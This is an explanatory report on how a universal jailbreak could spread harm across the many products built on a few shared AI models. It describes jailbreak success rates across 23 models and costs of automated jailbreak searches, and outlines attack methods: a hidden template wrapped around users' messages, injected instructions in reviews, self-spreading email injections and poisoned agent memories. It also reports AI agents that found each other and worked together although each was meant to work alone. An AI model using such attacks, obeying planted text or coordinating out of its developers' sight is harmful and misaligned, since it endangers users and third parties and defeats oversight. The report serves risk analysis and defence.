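# Systemic risk from a universal jailbreak of widely shared AI models

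## How thousands of products come to depend on a few models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. Few companies can afford to train such a model, so most businesses that want AI in a product rent one from its developer, the company that trained it, and write their own software around it. The result, such as a tutoring app, a bank's help desk or a coding tool, is called a downstream product, and the company that builds or operates it is called the deployer.

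Developers try to stop their models from giving some kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those protections. Because many products rely on the same model, a jailbreak found in one may work in others. This could create systemic risk, the risk that failures combine or spread until they damage a whole system. The seriousness of that risk depends partly on what ordinary products put between their users and the model.

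### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer tells an online shoe shop's support assistant that a pair of boots arrived with a split sole and asks for a refund.

The shop's software may first run its own filter on the message to catch abuse or card numbers. It then places the message below the system prompt, standing instructions that the customer never sees. These instructions give the assistant a name and tone, tell it the returns policy, and restrict it to orders and footwear. The software may also attach a page or two from the shop's help centre.

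The bundle travels over the internet to the computers that run the foundation model. It may pass through a classifier there, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Developers tend to aim their classifiers at a few serious dangers, such as biological weapons, so a complaint about boots isn't blocked. The model itself adds another layer of protection because its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests.

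The model needs the order record to handle the refund. If the shop has connected the model to tools, it first outputs a request in a fixed format to look up the order. The shop's software runs the lookup and returns the result, and the model continues. A second tool might issue the refund. The shop decides what the tools can access, and an assistant that can only read order records can do less damage than one that can also move money. The finished reply may go through another of the developer's classifiers and another of the shop's filters before the customer reads it.

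A safeguard is any measure in this chain meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. All products built on the same model share its refusal training and often the developer's classifiers, while each product has its own instructions, filters and choice of tools.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much protection deployers add. *2025*, a yearly market report from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), found that companies adapted models mostly by writing instructions for them, and next most often by supplying relevant documents. Only 16% of enterprise deployments counted as true agents, in which the model plans and carries out steps and adjusts to what happens. Most of the rest were fixed routines around a single call to a model. Agents have become much more common since then, but such light customization suggests that the typical product relies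 heavily on the model's own safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the products came with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A customer carries out a jailbreak when they word a message so that a shoe shop's AI assistant explains how to make a nerve agent. The customer is attacking the assistant's safeguards, and anyone harmed as a result is probably outside the conversation.

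In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. Suppose someone posts a product review containing an instruction to send the reader's home address to an outside website, and a customer later asks the shop's assistant to summarize the reviews. If nothing in the model's training or the shop's software separates the shop's instructions from the reviewer's, the model may follow both. The amount of harm depends on the product's tools and data, whereas the harm from a jailbreak usually comes from the answer itself.

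Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap, because an attacker can put jailbreak wording inside the planted text. When a customer talks a shop's assistant into a discount that its instructions forbid, some people call that a jailbreak and others a prompt injection, but the assistant has broken a business rule, not given dangerous help.

Many jailbreaks work for only one request or topic. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests, though researchers also use "universal" in other senses.

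### Where a product gets its model

Most deployers rent access to a model through an API, a standard connection between one company's software and another's, and pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the computers that process the requests. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 of the world's largest companies, conducted for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. About 80% were comfortable with this kind of direct hosting, twice the share in March 2024.

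The same model is often sold through several companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which Anthropic, for example, sells Claude on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter add another link by giving deployers one connection to hundreds of models. They can send each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest at that moment. A reseller may add its own filters, but the underlying model is the same.

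A deployer can also stay on a fixed older version, since an update may change the behaviour of a product the team has already tested. Wang and colleagues found significant use of OpenAI's earlier models, often because companies had adopted them early and the models still "work well enough".

Fine-tuning produces a model that differs more from the original. The deployer, or a firm it hires, trains the model further on its own examples, which alters the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This may remove some of the model's refusals, even if nobody intended it. Tully and colleagues found fine-tuning to be a niche practice among enterprises, and Wang and colleagues report that large firms have moved away from it while startups frequently fine-tune models they have downloaded. Distillation goes a step further and trains one model on the outputs of another. Demirer and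 colleagues found both fine-tuned and distilled models in commercial use.

A model can be downloaded when it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can obtain its parameters and run it. The developer cannot recall or update the copies, and there may be many. Demirer and colleagues found that 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts in late 2025. Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its customer-facing AI features, according to Tully and colleagues. Menlo Ventures estimated in *2026* (2026), the following year's edition of the same market report, that open-weight models handled 19% of enterprise usage in September 2026 but took only 4% of the spending, because they are so cheap. Spending on open-weight models is also concentrated. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news account of that report, put Moonshot AI's Kimi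 family at 61% of US enterprises' spending on these models, followed by DeepSeek at 15%.

How a product gets access to its model affects whether and how soon a developer's fix reaches it. Many companies never choose that route, because they buy finished applications. Tully and colleagues estimated that enterprises bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% the year before. An insurer that buys a claims assistant from a software firm takes on that firm's dependence on GPT or Claude, perhaps without knowing it.

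### How concentrated the market was in 2026

The most useful statistic for judging how far one jailbreak might reach would be a count of the products that depend on each model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* comes closest. Nearly all of its 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The sample is small and the researchers picked prominent products, so the finding is weak evidence about minor applications. But it covers the products that most people are likely to encounter, and the researchers had no declared stake in the ranking.

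The figure that three providers take 88% of enterprise spending on access to models comes from Tully and colleagues, who in December 2025 estimated the shares at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The month before, they had asked 495 decision-makers at US enterprises what share of their AI work ran on each model. To approximate spending, they weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and checked them against published financial results where these existed. The 88% is therefore an estimate of spending based largely on reported usage, and the report describes it as both "spending" and "usage". The report also discloses that its publisher, Menlo Ventures, is an investor in Anthropic.

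The figure is also out of date. In November 2026, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, a combined 95%. 岳 reports that the survey behind the new edition reached nearly 400 US decision-makers in September.

Wang and colleagues, writing for a firm that has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI led instead, with about 56% of large companies' spending in January 2026. Each investor had reason to favor the company it had backed, but the samples differ enough to explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding startups, and coding is where Anthropic is strongest.

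Payment records avoid some of the trouble with surveys. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) uses spending data from a company that handles other businesses' expenses, and counts how many of those businesses pay each provider any amount. In finance, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of financial firms had internal workflows that run on outside foundation models. The school also asked which providers the firms used.

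| Source and date | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Share of enterprise spending on model access | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of enterprise spending on model access | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of very large companies using the provider in production | 44% | 78% | not given |
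| Ramp, August 2026 | Share of US businesses paying the provider | 43.8% | 39.8% | not given |
| Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026 | Share of financial firms using the provider | 35% | 76% | 57% |

The first two rows show shares of a total. The other three count users, and their percentages can add up to more than 100 because a company can use several providers. The same providers lead under every method, though their order varies.

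Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three outside suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named. The survey covered all types of AI models, and only 17% of the uses it recorded involved foundation models, so the 44% does not contradict the other, higher figures. Official statistics lag behind, but an updated survey is under way, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

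Two findings suggest that the concentration will last. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find large economies of scale and scope in making foundation models, which may push the market further towards a few firms even though those firms compete fiercely today. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 companies with models on OpenRouter by December 2025, but only ten of them made closed models, a number unchanged since April.

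Individual models come and go much faster than the firms that make them. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter had about 60% of its traffic in December 2025, and none of them had existed in February. The exact shares mean little, because OpenRouter attracts startups and programmers, and *AI Premium*, a study that draws on the marketplace's own records, puts its traffic at roughly 2% of the world's. Still, many deployers move to the same new model within weeks of each other, so any weaknesses it has reach their products at about the same time.

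In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of large companies were using or testing three or more model families. That figure covers all of a company's projects, so any one product may still run on a single model. Demirer and colleagues, using data on actual usage, found that about half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and that most of the others sent more than 90% of their traffic to one.

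A provider's share is also only a rough guide to how similar the products built on its models are. Each provider sells several models and versions, with different safeguards. In January 2026, fewer than half of the OpenAI customers surveyed by Wang and colleagues had the company's newest model, GPT-5.2, in production. Anthropic's 55% share of spending therefore does not mean that the same prompt would jailbreak 55% of products. The market figures show that many products share models, but not whether this sharing would let one jailbreak cause all those products to fail.

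## What "universal" means for a jailbreak, and how far one travels

A jailbreak can be called "universal" because it works for many harmful requests, on many models, or in many products. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for all three. Systemic risk depends most on whether a jailbreak works in many products, but most of the evidence is about requests and models.

### Many requests, many models, many products

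Developers and the people who test their safeguards usually use "universal" to mean that a jailbreak works across requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of models released that July, defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a stricter definition, which requires a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information through a process of many steps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyber attacks.

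Breadth matters because serious misuse takes many exchanges. OpenAI expects that someone using a model for a cyber attack would need dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take far more effort and the model's work would get worse. A single wording that keeps working avoids both problems.

A jailbreak can work for many harmful questions and still be specific to one system. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports separate searches against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Each search produced a jailbreak that worked for a range of harmful questions on the system it was built for.

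A jailbreak can also work on many models but for only one request. Suppose someone words a question about a banned pesticide in a way that gets models from four companies to answer it. The wording depends on the pesticide, so it wouldn't help someone who wants malware.

A jailbreak can work across many products without working on many kinds of request or many models. Suppose a thousand products send their customers' messages to the same version of one model, and a certain wording gets that version to answer a single question it should refuse. That wording may work in most of the thousand products. But a jailbreak that works for every kind of request on a dozen models fails against a shoe shop's assistant if the shop's own filter rejects messages that have nothing to do with orders.

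The best-known early jailbreaks became famous for working on many models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an automated search on small open-weight models to find strings of near-gibberish that made the models comply when added to the end of a request. The strings also worked on closed models that weren't used in the search, succeeding for about half of the harmful requests on GPT-4 and two thirds on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such strings on 13 open-weight models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer announced a *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, a readable template that it said worked on all the leading models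 of the time. Developers have had time to train against both kinds of attack, and their newest models resist old tricks much better, but a template made entirely of published techniques still broke many models in 2026.

### One template on 23 models

An independent researcher came across that template in September 2025 while working on ways to detect misbehaving AI agents. Getting it to work on one model took two or three hours. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models. The user changes only the harmful request inserted into the text. The researcher has not released the template.

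For the main test, the researcher tried a refined version of the template on 23 models from seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. The test included no OpenAI models. Each model received 179 requests for help with cyber attacks, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, once in plain form and once inside the template. Where possible, the researcher repeated the test with reasoning switched on, so that the model worked through the request in writing before answering. Another AI model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied, and only a score of 1 counted as a success.

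The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers when someone uses the attack. It was between 84% and 100% on the nine weakest models, and zero on three recent ones from Anthropic. The table gives the results for 14 of the 23 models.

| Developer | Model | Success rate without reasoning | Success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
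| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | no such mode |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | under 1% | 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 0% | under 1% |
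| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13% | 0% |

Models from the same company differ as much as models from different companies. Anthropic and Meta each had one model that answered almost everything and a later one that answered almost nothing. Part of the improvement probably comes from safeguards outside the model. With the model's reasoning turned off, Meta's system blocked 114 of the 179 disguised requests to Muse Spark 1.1 before any answer came back. With reasoning on, it blocked all of them. The researcher suspects Meta monitors the model's written reasoning, though the company has not confirmed this. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, had no such external safeguards.

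Getting past one safeguard is not always enough. SpaceXAI's filters blocked between 30% and 41% of the harmful requests when the researcher asked them plainly. Inside the template, every request got through the filters, but the newer Grok models then refused nearly all of them. The disguise backfired with Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 15 of the plain requests, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public, but none of the disguised ones.

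Reasoning usually helped models resist the jailbreak. When Kimi K3 reasoned before answering, it explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt at least 86% of the time. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to comply with the template immediately and use the extra reasoning to make their harmful answers more detailed.

The template worked in every category of request, though not equally well. Averaged over all the runs, it succeeded on 47% of the cyber requests and 37% of the others. The gap was much wider on some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro without reasoning answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests but 35 of the other 150. By FAR.AI's three-quarters rule, the template is a universal jailbreak of that model for cyber attacks, but not for the other requests taken together.

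A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that the instructions would work. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok. Some of the technical instructions were incomplete or scientifically flawed, but the answers contained extensive, usable detail on topics with a high risk of misuse. The automated grader also made mistakes in about 1% of the successes, and the main results come from a single run of the 179 requests. These limitations are unlikely to account for a gap between 99% and zero, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

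The researcher also tried a variant that used the jailbreak against the user. In an informal trial on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the hidden template surrounded the user's innocent message, and the model gave dangerous advice to someone who appeared to be in distress. In downstream products, a dishonest reseller or app maker sits between the customer and the model and could add such text without the customer seeing it.

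### What a new jailbreak costs

The template test measured how far one fixed jailbreak travels, but it gives little idea of how hard it would be to find another. FAR.AI set out to estimate that difficulty. The team broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model.

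Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. The search also jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI estimates that finding one by this method would probably cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models, so the results are also evidence about transfer, meaning whether a jailbreak found on one model works on another. The team found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against the two weaker models, but none of them reached the three-quarters mark on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

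Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer, an incomplete one, when the independent researcher tried the template, but it was the cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. SpaceXAI may have blocked that particular template. Either way, a model's resistance to one famous jailbreak is poor evidence that it will resist others.

The dollar figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. Experienced jailbreakers could learn from the attempts that nearly worked, and for some models their expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The figures also leave out the time and skill needed to build the software. They are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

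FAR.AI argues that the safety of the whole field depends on its weakest widely available model, because an attacker who meets a refusal will try another model. The argument is persuasive when the attacker wants instructions and doesn't care where they come from, but less so when the attacker wants to make a particular bank's assistant misbehave. That attacker has to break whichever model the bank uses, so an easy jailbreak for Grok doesn't help if the bank uses Claude.

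### What expert testers found

AISI's testers are more skilled than FAR.AI's low-effort attacker and, in some tests, have much better access. Davies says they had broken every model they tried by December 2025, and therefore compares models by how long they take to break. One model took about ten minutes with an already public attack. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

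The times also vary with the subject and the developer. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests for help with biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, some took around half an hour and others around five hours. A jailbreak that works for most of what a model is supposed to refuse may therefore still fail on biological weapons, where developers have concentrated their efforts.

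Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards, not to the models' growing intelligence. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, models' scores on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. If that is right, deployers cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

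AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the testers needed six hours to develop one universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI made several changes to its safeguards afterwards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

To protect its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether the model stayed useful when jailbroken. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards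 running, the success rate was 10%, and further fixes reduced it to zero.

According to OpenAI, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

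AISI's testers had help that real attackers would lack. They could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would presumably need much longer. This difference in access and skill explains much of why AISI could jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol within hours while FAR.AI's entire search failed. FAR.AI also published its results three weeks after the launch, so it may have tested a version that already contained the fixes.

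Developers say their latest defences are stronger still. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had checked the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its newer classifiers. Both companies are assessing their own products, and AISI's past tests are another reason for caution. Davies notes that attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time the defenders improved.

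### Why jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's, even though the companies train their models separately. This is partly because the models learn from much of the same public text, and sometimes from each other's outputs, which tends to give them similar internal representations (the patterns of numbers in which a model encodes what it reads). A model's refusals depend on these representations. If two models encode requests in similar ways and have learned to refuse similar examples, a disguise that gets a request past one model's refusals will often get it past the other's.

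*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this explanation with 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer between two models if they represented harmless prompts similarly, and if it worked reliably on the first model. Jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as those that ask the model to play a character, transferred far more often than those written in a cipher, which seem to rely on quirks of individual models.

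This correlation could have another cause, such as similar models having had similar safety training. So the researchers used distillation to change the similarity directly. They trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions, which made the two models' representations more alike. Jailbreaks found on the trained model then worked more often on the model that had supplied the answers.

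The experiment measured transfer from the copy to the original. Transfer from the original to the copy seems likely too, since the two models resemble each other, and it would matter more to deployers. A company that distils its own small model from GPT or Claude gains some independence from the developer, but its model may still be vulnerable to some of the same jailbreaks. The company also loses the protection of the developer's classifiers unless it builds replacements.

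Shared representations help an attacker less when separate classifiers protect the model. Angell and colleagues studied open-weight models without such protection. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from the model's own refusals of dangerous biological requests, so that the two are less likely to fail together. It also tunes some classifiers to the internal activity of one model. A jailbreak that transfers from one company's model to another's still has to get past the second company's classifiers, which may have little in common with the first company's.

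A jailbreak can also work on many models without exploiting the same weakness in each. The independent researcher removed the parts of the template one at a time and measured the effect on several models. Removing one part lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other parts mattered a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. The template apparently works so widely because it combines several attacks, and different models are vulnerable to different ones. Another researcher independently arrived at a similar jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.2, which is some evidence that the models also share a weakness.

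*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on a model's inputs, meaning the words or images a user supplies, can transfer to other models. It also found that attacks on a model's representations, in which someone changes the numbers inside the model while it runs, generally fail on other models unless those models arrange their internal numbers in much the same way.

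The reason is easiest to see with two networks that behave identically. Suppose the first turns an input *x* into a list of numbers *h*(*x*), and decides whether to refuse by computing the score *w* · *h*(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. The second network stores the same information in rotated form, as *Qh*(*x*), and uses the rotated weights *Qw*. Rotating both lists leaves the score unchanged:

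(*Qw*) · (*Qh*(*x*)) = *w* · *h*(*x*)

The two networks therefore give every input the same score, so any change to the wording that defeats one also defeats the other. Suppose instead that an attacker adds a list of numbers *d* to *h*(*x*) inside the first network, which shifts its score by *w* · *d*. Adding the same *d* inside the second network shifts its score by (*Qw*) · *d*, which could be zero or have the opposite sign, so an attack that depends on the first network's internal arrangement may fail on the second.

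Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in practice when they attacked the representations of image classifiers and language models. The attacks succeeded against the models they were designed for and failed on others. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' results, because two models can represent the same requests as similar while storing them in different arrangements.

The distinction does little to protect downstream products, because their customers can reach the model only through its inputs, and attacks made through inputs can transfer. To change a model's internal numbers, attackers normally need to run the model themselves, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Attackers who can do that can also remove the safeguards altogether, so they don't need a jailbreak.

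### How universal the worst known jailbreaks are

None of the jailbreaks in the 2026 tests worked reliably on current models from all the main developers. The template came closest, since five of the seven developers had at least one model that answered 84% or more of the requests. But if we compare only the newest model tested from each developer, DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the only one that answered that many. The others answered between none and a fifth of the requests, even without reasoning.

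The template is therefore most dangerous to the many products that run on older versions or on open-weight models such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Kimi K3 is much harder to jailbreak than K2.5, but its release does not protect products that still run K2.5. Some developers have fixed the weakness that the template exploits, while others have released new models without fixing it.

Jailbreaks that cover a wide range of requests on one model are much more common. Skilled testers have found them even for well-defended systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. An attacker would probably need separate jailbreaks to break both Claude and GPT. But Anthropic and OpenAI together have most of the enterprise market, so a jailbreak that worked on only one company's models could still reach many products. It would also have to get past any instructions, filters and tool limits the deployers had added.

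## Which products fail with the model, and how the harms add up

The pass-through is a jailbreak's success rate against a downstream product divided by its success rate against the underlying model. If a jailbreak gets a model to answer 90 of 100 harmful requests directly, but gets a shop's assistant running on that model to answer only 30, the pass-through is one third. It can exceed one because deployers sometimes weaken the safeguards of the model they build on.

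### What a deployer can add

The cheapest protection is a narrow system prompt, such as an instruction to discuss only orders and footwear. It deters customers who casually ask for homework help, but it does much less against a determined attacker, because the model receives both the instruction and the attacker's message as text. A jailbreak that overcomes the developer's refusal training will probably overcome the system prompt too.

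Filters sit outside the model, so an attacker has to beat them separately, but many filters are themselves language models. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, explains that models with similar training share blind spots, so one hostile prompt can defeat both an assistant and the model that checks its work. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that got the same question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study measured mistakes on a benchmark, not responses to jailbreaks. A filter also has an easier job than the assistant because it can check the finished reply, where directions for making a nerve agent would stand out from the harmless text around them.

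Limited permissions don't depend on any model's judgement. If the shop's software rejects every refund larger than the original payment, no prompt can get a larger one. If the assistant can open only the signed-in customer's orders, jailbreaking it won't reveal anyone else's. These limits don't stop the assistant from giving dangerous advice.

A deployer can also require an employee to approve certain actions, which works well for a few large payments but badly for thousands of small steps. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, cautions in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that people tend to trust automated outputs too much. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, and the board considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in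 real time as the use of agents grows.

### What fine-tuning can take away

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Honest deployers have more reason to worry that ordinary, harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less severely.

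Deliberately removing safeguards still worked on newer models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues trained models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the fine-tuning services those companies sell. The trained models complied fully with requests for help with cyber attacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Few deployers would remove safeguards on purpose, so the experiment is better evidence about the worst case than about the typical fine-tuned product.

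Fine-tuning may also make products less alike. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture*, a personal blog post by elmerdata, a 2022 study of systems that make decisions about people found that sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on whether the systems failed the same people. The effect depended on how each system's builders had adapted the model. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a fine-tuned product could resist a wording that defeats the original model but still be jailbroken by an easier one.

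### Tests on real products

Most published tests attack a model directly. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, a 2025 study by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, instead tested 17 chatbots and text generators through their ordinary web pages. The team picked them from a list of the 50 most popular generative AI websites. It attacked each product with eight well-known types of jailbreak and tried each type 25 times for every goal. The testers typed the prompts and judged the answers by hand.

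The researchers jailbroke all 17 products in some way, though they had expected the products to have robust protections beyond those of the underlying models. The table gives average success rates for five of the eight goals.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacks in a single message | Attacks over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Help with crime | 20.7% | 39.5% |
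| The product's system prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| The model's training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal data | about 0% | 0% |

The choice of attacks partly explains the difference between the columns. The team used the two most effective multi-message methods it knew, but its six single-message methods included old ones that developers had already trained their models to resist.

The study doesn't give a pass-through because it didn't run the same attacks on the models on their own. It also covered products meant to answer almost anything, so a scope filter would have defeated their purpose. A product with a narrow purpose, such as a shoe shop's assistant, could use one and might do better. The low rates for personal data are less reassuring than they look because general chatbots seldom have access to a company's customer records. The results date from November 2024, and the models behind these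 products have changed several times since.

The evidence supports the view that, at least in 2024, jailbreaks that drew dangerous answers from a model usually also worked on general chatbots built on it. There is almost no useful evidence either way for narrow products with tools, and few deployers publish safety tests that would help.

### Dangerous information

Suppose the same jailbreak works in 1,000 products, and an attacker wants instructions for making a nerve agent. Once one product has given a complete and correct answer, the other 999 can add little. The harm depends on the most helpful answer available from any product, so adding up the harm from each product would overstate the total.

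The extra products still add some risk. If one deployer notices the attacker and closes the account, the attacker can move to another product. With 1,000 products to choose from, the attacker can also more easily find one whose deployer doesn't monitor use. More products may attract more attackers too, since some people will try a jailbreak in an app they already use but wouldn't seek out a vulnerable model.

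The same reasoning applies to competing models, which is why FAR.AI judges the field by its least secure model. Jailbreaking a closed model adds to the danger only to the extent that it gives better help than easily jailbroken open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference may be small for routine malware, but it could be large for a long and difficult cyber attack.

### Money and data

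Losses add up when each product controls something of its own. Suppose 1,000 shops let their assistants issue refunds of up to £50 without approval, and a jailbreak gets each assistant to pay 40 false claims of £50 before the shop notices. Each shop loses £2,000, so together they lose £2 million, and every additional shop would add another £2,000. Stolen customer records add up similarly, except where the same person is a customer of several shops.

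These losses could happen without a shared model, but a shared model makes them easier to cause. The thief can reuse one trick instead of working out a new one for each shop, and most of the remaining work is opening accounts and submitting claims, which software can do. Permissions and spending limits cap each loss, and the caps differ from shop to shop even when the model is identical.

The total harm can exceed the sum of what each victim would lose if attacked alone, because the victims may all need the same help at the same time. A single shop can call in a security firm the same afternoon, but a thousand shops attacked at once would have to queue while the thefts continued. UK Finance (2026), the British banking industry's trade body, reports that the Bank of England is considering tests built around this problem, in which AI-enabled attacks disrupt many firms simultaneously and leave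 them less time to respond.

### Hostile instructions that spread

A prompt injection spreads on its own when it makes the model copy the hostile text into output that another agent will read, so the attacker only has to reach the first victim.

In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built email assistants to test whether hostile text could spread from one to another. Each assistant stores incoming mail and looks up related messages when it drafts a reply. If one of those messages contains the hostile text, the model may copy it into the reply, along with private details from the user's mailbox. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process can repeat. The attack worked with versions of Gemini and GPT-4 and with the open-weight model LLaVA, both to send spam and to extract personal data.

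*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger simulation, with up to a million agents that talked in random pairs and could remember images from earlier conversations. The researchers placed one specially altered image in one agent's memory. With no further action by the attacker, the number of affected agents grew exponentially until nearly all the agents behaved harmfully. Every agent ran the same model, so an image that worked on one worked on the others. The spread dies out if agents lose the image fast enough relative to how fast they pass it on.

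All of this evidence comes from experiments on systems that the researchers built or simulated. The models tested are old, and current ones resist hostile instructions better. Real agents also don't chat with random strangers a million at a time. But far more agents now read and send messages without a person checking each one, and a self-spreading prompt needs those conditions.

Gradient Institute reports that during 2026, AI agents in training and testing at leading developers found each other and began to work together, although each was supposed to work alone. The incidents suggest that agents can find channels their developers never intended. Such channels could also carry hostile text, although nobody had planted a self-copying prompt in these cases.

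Where attacks can spread, how well a product is protected matters less than what it connects to. A well-protected assistant may receive the hostile text from a trusted supplier's poorly protected one. The Financial Stability Board describes a related danger, that a compromised agent could disrupt the databases, software and other agents it connects to, but cites no case of this happening.

### Common shock and contagion

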